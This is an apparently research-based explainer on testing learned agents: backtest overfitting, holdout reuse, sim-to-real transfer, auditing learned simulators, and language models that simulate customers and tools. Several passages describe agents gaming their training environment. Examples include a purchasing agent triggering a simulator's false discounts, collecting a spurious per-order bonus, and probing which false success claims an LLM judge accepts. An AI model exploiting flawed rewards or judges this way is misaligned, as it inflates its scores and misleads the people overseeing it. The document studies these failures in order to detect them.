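Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, tested forecasts of US stock returns on years kept out of training. For each test year, they trained models with several settings on an earlier period, picked the setting that did best on the next 12 years, and retrained with it on both periods combined.

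| Test year | Train with each setting | Pick the best setting | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1963–1974 | 1975–1986 | 1963–1986 |
| 1988 | 1963–1975 | 1976–1987 | 1963–1987 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 2019 | 1963–2006 | 2007–2018 | 1963–2018 |

The 33 test years form one long record in which every forecast relied on earlier data. Li and colleagues also tried dropping the oldest years as they went, but the results were slightly worse.

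Sometimes the training and test periods need a gap between them, because the outcome of a training example can become known long after its date. Suppose the purchasing agent trains on orders up to December 31, and its reward includes a charge for late parts. An order placed on December 20 that arrives on January 25 would give the agent information about January's deliveries, which should be reserved for the test. The company should drop every training order whose outcome it did not yet know on December 31. Traders call this purging. If they also train on data from after the test period, they leave out an additional stretch right after it, because market conditions persist for a while. They call this stretch an embargo.

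Inputs also need a delay. Companies publish their 2009 accounts during 2010, so Li and colleagues used them only to forecast returns from July 2010 onward.

### Signals that researchers discovered later

Walk-forward testing keeps future returns out of a model's training, but it doesn't control how researchers chose the model's inputs. Many studies use signals that academics have published as predictors of stock returns. Most of these signals were unknown for much of the test period, so an investor in 1987 could not have known to pick them.

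To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues built signals by applying 76 transformations, such as ratios and yearly changes, to 240 accounting items. After they removed meaningless and duplicate signals, 18,113 remained. They gave these to a model that adds up many small decision trees, and gave a collection of published signals to another model of the same kind. The figures below are for portfolios that put equal money into each stock, before trading costs.

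| Input signals | Return per month | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18,113 signals built by formula | 0.95% | 1.02 |
| A collection of published signals | 5.14% | 3.64 |

Hindsight probably explains only part of the difference. Li and colleagues emphasize the value of choosing inputs well, and cite an estimate that publication bias in the published signals is only about 12 percent. An investor could also have made some of those choices at the time. A simple rule that ranked the 18,113 signals each year by past performance, then traded on the best tenth and against the worst tenth, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.60. That is less than half of 3.64, so a walk-forward test with published signals can greatly overstate what an investor could have earned.

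Engineers can leak a test period into an agent in the same way. If they wrote the purchasing agent's instructions after noticing which suppliers failed in 2024, 2024 is no longer a clean test, even if the model never trained on an order from that year.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, object to relying on one held-out period. Researchers usually know how markets behaved in it, a short period can pass a bad strategy or fail a good one by chance, and the test ignores how many strategies the researcher tried. They instead measure how often the best strategy in one half of the data falls below the median in the other half:

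1. Record the results of every strategy tried, over the same periods.
2. Cut the record into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Use half the blocks to select a strategy and the other half to test it, and repeat this for every way of choosing the halves.
4. In each split, find the strategy that did best in the selection half and note its rank in the test half.
5. Calculate the share of splits in which that strategy ranked below the median. This is the probability of backtest overfitting.

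Suppose the company has only four checkpoints, with these average leads over the script in cents per order:

| Checkpoint | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 77.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70.0 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 42.5 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 45.0 |

Four quarters can be split into halves in six ways:

| Select on | Winner | Test on | Winner's rank in the test |
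|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, Q2 | A | Q3, Q4 | 4th |
| Q1, Q3 | A | Q2, Q4 | 4th |
| Q1, Q4 | A | Q2, Q3 | 4th |
| Q2, Q3 | B | Q1, Q4 | 2nd |
| Q2, Q4 | B | Q1, Q3 | 2nd |
| Q3, Q4 | B | Q1, Q2 | 2nd |

The checkpoint that wins in the selection half ranks below the median in the test half in three of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 50 percent. Checkpoint A has the best result for the full year, but only because of the first quarter. Whenever that quarter is in the selection half, A wins there and then ranks last in the test half.

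Real applications need more blocks. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16, which gives 12,870 splits, and suggest rejecting a strategy if the probability is above 5 percent. If no strategy has skill, the winner of one half is about equally likely to land above or below the median in the other, so the probability should be near 50 percent. It was 55 percent for the search through 8,800 trading rules on random prices, and fell to 13 percent when the researchers added a real monthly pattern. The method distinguished the two cases, but the 5 percent limit would have rejected the winning rule even when the pattern was real.

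The probability can also be high because all the candidates are good and differ mainly by luck. A low probability does not show that the backtest is correct, because a flaw that helps the same strategy in every block makes that strategy's lead look more consistent. Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest probability, since the search would overfit to the test.

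### How repeated use wears out a holdout

A holdout gives an unbiased score only as long as nobody uses its results to improve the agent. If engineers test an agent on held-out orders, reword its instructions and test it again, they learn a little about those particular orders from each score. After enough rounds, they have fitted the agent to the holdout as well as to the training data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50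 percent on new data.

A remedy called Thresholdout puts a program between the researcher and the holdout. When the researcher requests a score, the program compares the training average with the held-out average. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the researcher learns only that they roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it returns no more scores. The program also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so the researcher can't work out the exact held-out average by trial and error.

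Suppose the threshold is about 15 cents and the purchasing agent leads by 67 cents on its training orders. If the held-out lead is 60 cents, the program returns 67 cents. If it is 20 cents, the program returns roughly 20 cents and deducts one from the budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result, though its settings were looser than the mathematical guarantee requires.

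*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied the same problem in machine learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores each submission on hidden answers. It describes how a competitor with no model can climb the leaderboard by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above 50 percent, and taking a majority vote of them. With 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, 1,000 random submissions are enough for the vote to score about 61 percent on the leaderboard, though it would score 50 percent on new answers.

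The Ladder shows a competitor's new score only if it beats their previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. One version sets the margin to the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If the difference in savings between two purchasing agents has a standard deviation of $6 per order, the margin on 2,500 held-out orders is 12 cents. An agent that beats the previous best by 8 cents would get the old score back, so its engineers would learn little from the attempt.

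With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden answers, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely grows with the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm, but the competition had seen little overfitting for it to prevent.

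The guarantee weakens if one competitor uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten teams at one company that share their results would therefore need about ten times as many held-out orders as one team. If the simulator can easily generate new orders, it is simpler to use a fresh set for each test and save these methods for recorded orders and handmade tasks, which run out.

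### What each kind of holdout can reveal

Engineers who train agents in a simulator can hold out more than periods of time. The table starts with the least revealing option.

| Held out | Example for the purchasing agent | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Fresh random orders | Selection luck and memorized orders |
| New tasks | Types of parts it has never bought | Tricks that work only on familiar tasks |
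| New simulator parameters | Scarcer stock and longer delays | Reliance on particular settings |
| A second simulator, written independently | Another team's model of the suppliers | Flaws in every version of the first simulator |

New seeds, tasks and parameters all run through the same code. If that code wrongly makes every supplier answer every request, an agent can profit from the error in every one of these tests, and only testing in the second simulator can reveal it.

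Testing a trading strategy on many artificial price histories is similar to testing an agent on new seeds and parameters. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, trained a neural network to generate new histories resembling a given set. For 73% to 100% of strategy settings, depending on the test, these histories led to the same verdict as histories from the true process. But the true processes were simple formulas, so the result is little evidence about real markets, and all the artificial histories share whatever errors the network has learned.

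### Overfitting to a sample of simulators

In domain randomization, engineers train a policy on many versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn values for parameters such as friction or delay. Training can use only a limited number of versions, and the policy will fit those better than the rest. Engineers can also test the policy on new versions.

Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the return of policy $\theta$ in the version with parameters $\xi$. Its average over the whole family of versions is $J(\theta)$, and its average over $n$ sampled versions is $\hat J_n(\theta)$. *Simulation optimization bias* is the amount by which the best score on the sample overstates the best achievable score on the family, on average:

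$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta)$$

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is never negative. Let $\theta^*$ be the best policy for the whole family. On any sample, the best policy for that sample scores at least as high as $\theta^*$ does. Averaging over samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\hat J_n(\theta^*)\right] = J(\theta^*)$$

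For example, suppose steel prices rise in half of the purchasing simulator's versions and fall in the other half. Stocking up early saves $4 per order if prices rise and loses $4 if they fall. Buying as needed saves $1 either way, so it is the better policy on average across the whole family of versions. But a training sample may contain mostly versions with rising prices, and an agent trained on it will learn to stock up.

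| Versions sampled | Average best score on the sample | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $1.75 | $0.75 |
| 3 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| 10 | $1.16 | $0.16 |

This is a form of selection luck in which the noise comes from the choice of simulator versions and the training algorithm does the selecting. Using more versions never increases the bias, because a policy's score on $n+1$ versions is the average of its $n+1$ scores with one version left out each time. No single policy can score higher, on average, than the best policies chosen separately for each of those smaller samples.

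### A stopping rule for training

The engineers want to know how far their policy $\theta^c$ falls short of the best policy for the family, $J(\theta^*) - J(\theta^c)$. They can't calculate this, but they can train rival policies on fresh versions and see how much better the rivals do there:

$$\hat G_n(\theta^c) = \max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta) - \hat J_n(\theta^c)$$

The rivals have a home advantage because they trained on the versions used for the comparison. On average, $\hat G_n$ therefore overstates the true shortfall by exactly $b_n$, which makes it a cautious estimate. The stopping rule works as follows:

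1. Train the policy on a random sample of simulator versions.
2. Train several rivals, each on its own fresh sample, starting from a copy of the policy.
3. Run the policy and each rival in the rival's versions, with the same starting conditions and random seeds.
4. If a rival loses in some version, replace it there with a better rival, or count the difference as zero if there is none.
5. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average difference by resampling the results.
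6. Stop if the limit is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, train again with more versions.

Suppose the purchasing agent saves $9.00 per order in its rivals' versions of the simulator, and the rivals save $9.40. If the upper limit on the average difference is 55 cents and the company tolerates only 30 cents, the company keeps training the agent. The method takes a lot of computing, most of it for rivals that the company will never deploy. It also needs good rivals, since weak ones make the agent's shortfall look too small.

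The researchers tested the method in 2019 on two small machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its center, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. They trained the policies in simulation, then ran each one 40 times on the real plate and 10 times on the real cart. Policies trained on a single version of the simulator solved the simulated tasks, but on the hardware they succeeded in only two trials with the plate and none with the cart. Policies trained on randomized versions mostly succeeded. These included policies from an earlier randomization method without the stopping rule, so the experiments are better evidence for randomization than for the rule.

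### When reality is outside the family

The stopping rule assumes that the real environment is one more draw from the family of simulator versions, which the researchers acknowledge nobody can guarantee. The gap between simulation and reality was larger for the cart than for the plate. They attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. If the simulator has no parameter for such an effect, no random draw will include it.

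If the real environment is outside the family of simulators, the rule can approve a policy that exploits the simulator. Suppose every version of the purchasing simulator pays buyers a false $3 per order for sending many requests. The agent and its rivals all learn to collect it, so it changes neither the rivals' 40-cent advantage nor the upper limit. With enough training versions, the limit will fall below the tolerance even though every score still includes the false $3.

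Even if reality belongs to the family, the limit applies to the average shortfall across versions, so an agent could do well on average and badly in the version that matches the real suppliers. The company should also plot the agent's return against each parameter and look for sudden drops within the plausible range.

### Moving a policy to a second simulator

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains why randomizing a single physics simulator has limited effect. Engineers can change its friction or masses, but every version still calculates contacts, motors and the passage of time by the same methods, so the versions remain similar.

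Lei and colleagues trained a humanoid robot's policies in three simulators at once, then tested them in a fourth, MuJoCo, which they had kept out of training. Their success there was 52.8 percent higher than that of policies trained only in IsaacSim. Engineers who train in every simulator they have will need another one for this test.

Many policies transfer well between simulators. *UniLab* (2026) reports moving policies in both directions between two physics engines and running 100 episodes for each combination. Walking, dancing and wall-flip policies succeeded every time, and only the shuttle-run policies did noticeably worse. The researchers kept each policy's original reward settings, so a different scoring method could not explain any change in score.

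A gain can also disappear when the experiment is repeated in the same simulator. *PhySA* (2026) describes a method for making a simulated humanoid move more smoothly, which reduced joint acceleration by 59.5 percent in one run. Three new runs in the same simulator averaged a 7.2 percent reduction, and three in a second physics engine averaged 2.2 percent. Neither average is statistically distinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the drop occurred in the original simulator, so the first result was probably due to luck rather than a simulator flaw. Testing on new seeds before changing simulators helps engineers avoid mistaking noise for a simulator flaw.

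If a policy fails in the second simulator, that simulator may be at fault. *SKooP* (2026) notes that Isaac Gym, another physics simulator, by default gives the spinning parts of a robot's motors zero inertia. The same setting causes failure in MuJoCo, so the researchers used a small positive value for their MuJoCo tests. A second simulator is more useful if its builders have validated it against the physical robot, as they did with the MuJoCo model in *Too Much of a Good Thing*.

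For the purchasing agent, a second team could write a simulator from old supplier emails without seeing the first team's code. Suppose that team concludes from the emails that suppliers stop answering buyers who often ask for quotes but seldom order, and includes this in its simulator. The agent asks for quotes more often than the script does, so it loses more replies, and its lead over the script falls from 40 cents in the first simulator to 15 in the second. The company can then search the emails for the cause of the drop and, if the second team is right, add the behavior to the first simulator.

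Two simulators can still share an error. If both teams take their list of suppliers from the current database, neither simulator will include the suppliers that have gone out of business. For agents that talk to customers, a second language model playing the customer is an easy substitute for a second simulator. But it may be as polite and cooperative as the first because both models learned from similar text.

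## Checking simulators that are themselves learned models

A learned simulator is a model trained to predict how an environment responds. Its assumptions are spread over millions of numerical weights, so engineers can't list them by reading code, as they can with a handwritten simulator. They have to check its behavior instead. They also can't fix one flaw in isolation, because retraining the model can change its predictions everywhere. The most detailed evidence comes from walking robots, and it applies partly by analogy to the language models that now simulate customers and tools.

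### How errors grow from one prediction to the next

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that replaces the physics engine for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The same network underlies the earlier work that used uncertainty penalties to train real robots from recorded data.

The network's input is the robot's recent states and the commands sent to its motors. Each state consists of 45 numbers, such as body speed, tilt and joint angles. The network predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later, adds that prediction to its input, and predicts again. Simulating a two-second walk takes 100 predictions, so an error in an early one can affect all the later ones.

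Engineers usually test learned simulators one step ahead, giving them a recorded state each time, so the test doesn't show how a model performs when its input contains its own earlier errors. Singh trained some models to predict a single step and others to predict eight steps in a row from their own output. The table shows the error of the single-step models divided by that of the eight-step models, on walks kept out of training.

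| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The single-step models do better on the usual test but much worse over 100 steps, which is how many steps each simulated robot takes per policy update.

Singh also started pairs of simulations from almost identical states and measured how fast the difference between them grew or shrank. In the single-step models it grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, or by a factor of $e^{0.61 \times 2} \approx 3.4$ over two seconds. In the eight-step models the rate was −0.43, so the difference shrank to about 42 percent of its original size in the same time. Both simulations can settle on the same wrong motion, so a shrinking difference doesn't mean the model is accurate. In one group, 17 simulators were less accurate at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, and in 15 of those the difference was shrinking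 or steady.

Compressing a model can do damage that barely shows in a one-step test. After Singh deleted the smallest 30 percent of the weights, the models kept 90 percent of their advantage over a no-change forecast at one step, but only 39 percent at 100 steps.

### Why training finds the favorable errors

Suppose a learned model of suppliers is right in 99 percent of situations, but in the other 1 percent it grants a $50 discount that no real supplier would give. If a buyer meets these situations as often as they occur in the company's records, it falsely appears to save an extra 50 cents per order on average. An agent that can cause these situations, perhaps by wording its request in a certain way, can collect the false $50 discount on every order.

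Reinforcement learning tends to find behavior whose reward the simulator overestimates and to avoid behavior whose reward it underestimates. A learned simulator may be 99 percent accurate on the situations in its records, but training changes which situations come up. Training can also push the agent into situations unlike any in the records, where a neural network still produces a prediction but has little basis for it.

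### Robots that fell only outside the simulator

Singh rebuilt the Robotic World Model and trained it on the one recording its developers had released, 200 seconds of simulated walking in which the robot trots on flat ground throughout and never falls. Singh then trained policies in three of these rebuilt simulators. The policies fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes inside the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes when run in a separate physics model.

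Their simulated returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' own version of the simulator fell in only 10 percent of its physics episodes, but its simulated return was 2.07, so choosing by simulated return would have selected a policy that couldn't walk.

One cause was that the recording contained no falls, so the separate network that determines when a simulated episode ends in a fall had no examples to learn from. Even when given the true motion leading up to a fall, it predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. The policies had also moved away from the data, with simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than those of the developers' finished walking policy.

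The missing falls can't be the whole explanation. The developers' version of the simulator also predicted none of the eight falls of the policy trained in it, yet that policy usually stayed up. The developers' simulator had probably learned from far more data, since the released recording has only 10,000 steps and the developers report using 6 million. Adding an uncertainty penalty didn't fix the rebuilt simulator. Of two policies trained with the penalty, the first stood still and the second fell every time.

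### Why disagreement and accuracy were not enough

The developers' version makes five predictions at each step and penalizes the policy when they disagree. Singh found that this disagreement ranked the simulator's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within the spread between the predictions, whereas about 68 percent would if the spread were a proper standard deviation. These outcomes may have come from recordings the model had trained on.

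Singh would have had to multiply the spread of the five predictions by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps to cover 68 percent of outcomes. Engineers can correct a constant understatement by increasing the weight of the penalty, but this one grows, so no single weight is right for both the start and the end of an episode. The five predictions agree too closely partly because their networks share 89 percent of their parameters. The software also averages the predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all five networks, which keeps their separate errors from accumulating.

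A penalty can also be too strong. Singh trained another simulator from scratch on 6 million steps from the physics model, and its predictions disagreed more. A policy trained in it learned to end each simulated episode almost immediately, after one step instead of 228, because the penalty for continuing outweighed any reward for walking.

Prediction accuracy was no better as a guide. Singh took the developers' version, trained it a little further on data from the physics model, and saved 18 copies at different points. All 18 predicted the physics model better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Singh then trained two or three policies in each copy and scored how well they followed walking commands. A copy failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15. For comparison, the developers' finished policy scores 0.942 and standing still scores 0.069. Thirteen of the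 18 copies failed, including the three with the lowest eight-step error. At the original learning rate, all four copies saved after 20 small updates failed, as did one of the four saved after five.

Longer-range error was not clearly useful either. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with walking was 0.16 (95 percent interval −0.34 to 0.65).

### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

A better check was to take a policy already known to walk and run it in the learned simulator. If it falls there, or follows commands much worse than in the physics model, the simulator is wrong about something that matters for walking. The table compares the developers' version with one that Singh trained from scratch on the 6 million steps, using the longer of two training runs.

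| | Developers' version | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Error, 1 step ahead | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error, 8 steps ahead | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Error, 100 steps ahead | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error, 368 steps ahead | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Trusted policy's simulated falls | 0% | 39% |
| Trusted policy's reward for following commands, as a share of its reward in the physics model | 87% | 47% |

The new simulator is more accurate up to 100 steps, but a policy that walks well in the physics model often falls in the new simulator. Singh attributes part of the trouble with the simulators trained from scratch to weighting different kinds of error wrongly and stopping training too early, after a fraction of one pass through the data.

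Across the developers' version and its 18 copies, the trusted policy's reward had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how well newly trained policies walked. The disagreement between predictions while the trusted policy was walking had a slightly higher correlation, 0.84. Eight-step error had a correlation of about −0.4, so it tended to rank worse simulators above better ones.

These results need confirmation. Singh preregistered the trusted-policy test only as a secondary question, and the primary comparisons were inconclusive. All 19 simulators descend from one original, so the test may measure little more than how far each copy had moved from the simulator in which the trusted policy learned to walk. A trusted policy also stays in familiar situations, so it can miss an error that only a new policy would reach. A team building its first simulator may not have a trusted policy, although the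 purchasing company can use the scripted buyer.

The audit used no real robot. Singh built the physics model by hand and adjusted it using a recording from another simulator. The main evidence that the physics model is realistic is that the developers' policy fell in it only once in 80 episodes. Singh's own policies had little training, and even the ones that could walk fell far more often than the developers' policy. The audit therefore shows that policies can fail when they move from a learned simulator to a physics engine, but not how they would perform on hardware.

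### Training the simulator against its worst policies

Engineers can also look for harmful errors while they build the simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that a simulator should be accurate about the return of every policy, including the one it misjudges most. In the notation of the fidelity gap, the aim is

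$$\min_{\text{simulator}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

Searching every policy for the worst gap is impractical, so they train a second network, the critic, to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Given a situation $s$, an action $a$ and the situation $s'$ that follows, the critic outputs a score $D(s,a,s')$. It learns to make the following difference as large as possible:

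$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{real}}\left[D(s,a,s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{sim}}\left[D(s,a,s')\right]$$

Limiting how quickly the score can change between similar situations stops the critic from exaggerating tiny differences, so its scores differ greatly only where the simulator's predictions are far off.

The next step is to train an agent whose reward is the simulator's error. It acts in the real environment and learns to reach the places where the simulator is most wrong. The engineers add the data it collects to the training set, retrain the simulator and the critic, and repeat.

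Dann and colleagues prove that this search limits the fidelity gap. Let $J_{\text{err}}(\pi)$ be the total prediction error that policy $\pi$ runs into during an episode, let $L$ be the most that future reward can change per unit of change in the situation, and let $\gamma$ be the discount on later rewards, a number just below 1. Then

$$\max_\pi \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right| \le \gamma L\, \max_\pi J_{\text{err}}(\pi)$$

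Suppose each dollar of error in a simulated price can change later savings by at most $10, and no policy can encounter more than 20 cents of price error per order. Then the simulator's estimate of any policy's savings can't be off by more than about $2 per order. This guarantee depends on finding the policy that encounters the most error, which a search may miss in practice. The critic also counts errors that don't affect reward, so the agent may spend time on those.

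Dann and colleagues first tested the method's accuracy on five simulated machines, including a pendulum and a hopping robot. The initial data contained few examples of difficult moments such as hitting the ground or reaching a joint's limit. The method reduced error at those moments by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. Average error also fell on four machines but rose on the pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076. Ordinary training used only the initial data, while the method could collect more, so the extra data may explain much of the gain.

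In a second experiment, each method could take a million steps in the true environment to build a simulator for each of four control tasks. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator and measured its return in the true environment. Policies from the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. The comparison method collected data with an agent that sought ordinary reward, and its simulators produced useless policies on three tasks. The "true" environments were again physics engines, where mistakes do no damage. A real robot sent to find its simulator's worst errors could break, and a purchasing agent sent to do the same would bother many real suppliers.

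### Language models that play customers

A language model can serve as a learned simulator without any special training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that read an agent's action and write the web page, program output or user's reply that follows. One study it cites found that such predictions were about 99 percent accurate for a single step in structured text environments. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 40 percent of 50-step episodes would contain at least one error. Conversations often have no single correct reply, so researchers have to compare patterns of behavior instead.

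Zhou and colleagues did this in the customer-service study with 451 people and 165 tasks. They had 31 language models play the same customers and measured four kinds of behavior:

- Communication style covers such things as message length and politeness.
- Information pattern is how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers expressions of doubt and questions to the agent.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

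In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with just a name and a postal code, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it answered in full sentences and the conversation took three turns.

For each feature, the researchers compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

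GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The User-Sim Index averages the four behavioral scores with two others. One measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the other measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing groups of people with one another gave 92.7.

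| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The index is a rough guide. It relies on word and phrase lists, and it counts frustration anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. It also compares averages, so a simulator could match the human rate of impatience by making every customer slightly impatient, even if only a few real customers are furious. The separate scores are more useful to an engineer than the total. For example, DeepSeek's 45.1 for style is a reason to test an agent on curt and badly written messages.

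Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not reliably help. In a test on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but now expressed doubt about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### An easy simulator is not proof of exploitation

The agent in the customer-service study succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, but it had not trained with any of those simulators. To show that training exploits an easy environment, researchers would have to test an agent before and after training, with both simulated customers and people.

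Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 70 to 85 percent with simulated customers and from 60 to 63 percent with people. The 10-point gap before training reflects how easy the simulated customers are. Training widens the gap to 22 points. The additional 12 points are the excess gap, with the untrained agent as the reference policy, and they suggest that the agent learned something that works only on simulated customers.

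Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, ran a similar comparison, but only with simulated users. They made a cooperative simulator less forthcoming by replacing each sentence of its replies with the word "inaudible", with a probability of up to 40 percent. The simulated user still knew everything and didn't realize the agent had missed anything. The researchers trained two small models from the Qwen3.5 family on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings. These are the success rates of the larger model, in percent, where "masked" means a 40 percent chance of losing each sentence:

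| Training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| With complete replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| With masked replies | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Every agent scored lower when replies were masked, so complete replies make the task easier. But there is little sign that agents learned to exploit them during training. On τ²-bench, training with complete replies raised scores by 7.2 points when agents were tested with complete replies and by 9.2 when they were tested with masked ones. On ToolWOZ, the gains were 8.2 and 5.6 points. The differences between the two gains, −2.0 points on τ²-bench and 2.6 on ToolWOZ, are small given that three runs of one setup differed by as much as 6.1 points.

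Training with masked replies gave no improvement beyond noise. When told to ask more questions, the agent asked five times as often after a masked reply, but its success hardly changed. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't tell which missing details mattered.

In the revised training method, the agent writes down before each action what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to get it. When the agent writes the same description in several attempts at a task, the training algorithm compares what it did next and gives more credit to the choices that turned out better. On ToolWOZ, the larger model trained this way with masked replies succeeded in 81.5 percent of masked tasks, compared with 74.8 percent for ordinary training. When trained with the same method but only on complete replies, it still succeeded in 80.8 percent of masked tasks. Most of the improvement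 therefore seems to come from the method rather than from practice with difficult users.

The same language model played the users in training and testing in the main experiments, so the results don't show how the agents would do with people or even with a different simulator. The agent can also tell from the word "inaudible" that something is missing, but it gets no such sign when a customer forgets to mention a budget.

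### Language models that play tools

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, a system in which a language model replaces the software an agent uses. OpenAI's o4-mini received descriptions of the tools, one example episode and everything that had happened so far. It wrote each tool's reply and decided at the end whether the agent had succeeded. When a reply requires a customer record that isn't in the language model's instructions, the model makes one up, including the birth date and payment card.

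The researchers first trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, on example episodes. They then gave it reinforcement learning on office tasks that involve one application, using either Simia or the real software from the benchmark OfficeBench. The test used real software and harder tasks:

| | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After training with real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
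| After training with Simia | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The agent did better after training in the less realistic environment. The researchers think this happened because the real software returns short, fixed error messages, while o4-mini explained what was wrong, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. A simulator's inaccuracies can therefore help an agent learn, as long as the engineers measure the result outside the simulator.

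This is stronger evidence than another simulated test would be, but it comes from one model and one benchmark. Training lasted only 64 steps, and a longer run would give the agent more time to discover which false claims of success o4-mini accepts. On τ²-bench, reinforcement learning with Simia raised another model's average from 49.3 to 51.0 percent. That test used real software tools, but GPT-4.1 played the customers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may introduce biases that differ from real deployments.

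### Checking again as the policy changes

A learned simulator that was accurate early in training may become wrong later, because training takes the policy to new situations. Engineers therefore need to repeat the checks during training. The following procedure combines the robot results with Zhou and colleagues' advice on human testing. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Look for outcomes missing from the data.** List the ways the task can fail and count the records of each. If there are none of some kind, collect examples or keep the agent away from situations where that failure is likely.
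2. **Test predictions over whole episodes.** Start from records that the simulator did not train on, let it run on its own output for as long as a training episode lasts, and compare its error with that of a no-change forecast.
3. **Run policies whose real results are known.** A trusted policy should score about as well as it does in reality, and a policy known to fail should fail. One policy known to fall would have exposed Singh's rebuilt simulators.
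4. **Train in short rounds.** After each round, measure how far the policy's situations lie from the data, then run the policy outside the simulator on a small batch of tasks. For agents that talk to customers, that means conversations with people on a mix of easy and hard tasks.
5. **Treat every retrained simulator as a new one.** Add some of the new records to its training data and keep the rest for testing. Then repeat the checks and train the policy again, since Singh's fine-tuning ruined one simulator in only five updates.

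Suppose the purchasing company trains a language model on old emails to play suppliers, so that its agent can learn to negotiate. After each round, the agent and the scripted buyer both negotiate with real suppliers over 400 orders. Together they make eleven requests per order at 20 cents each, so each check costs about $880.

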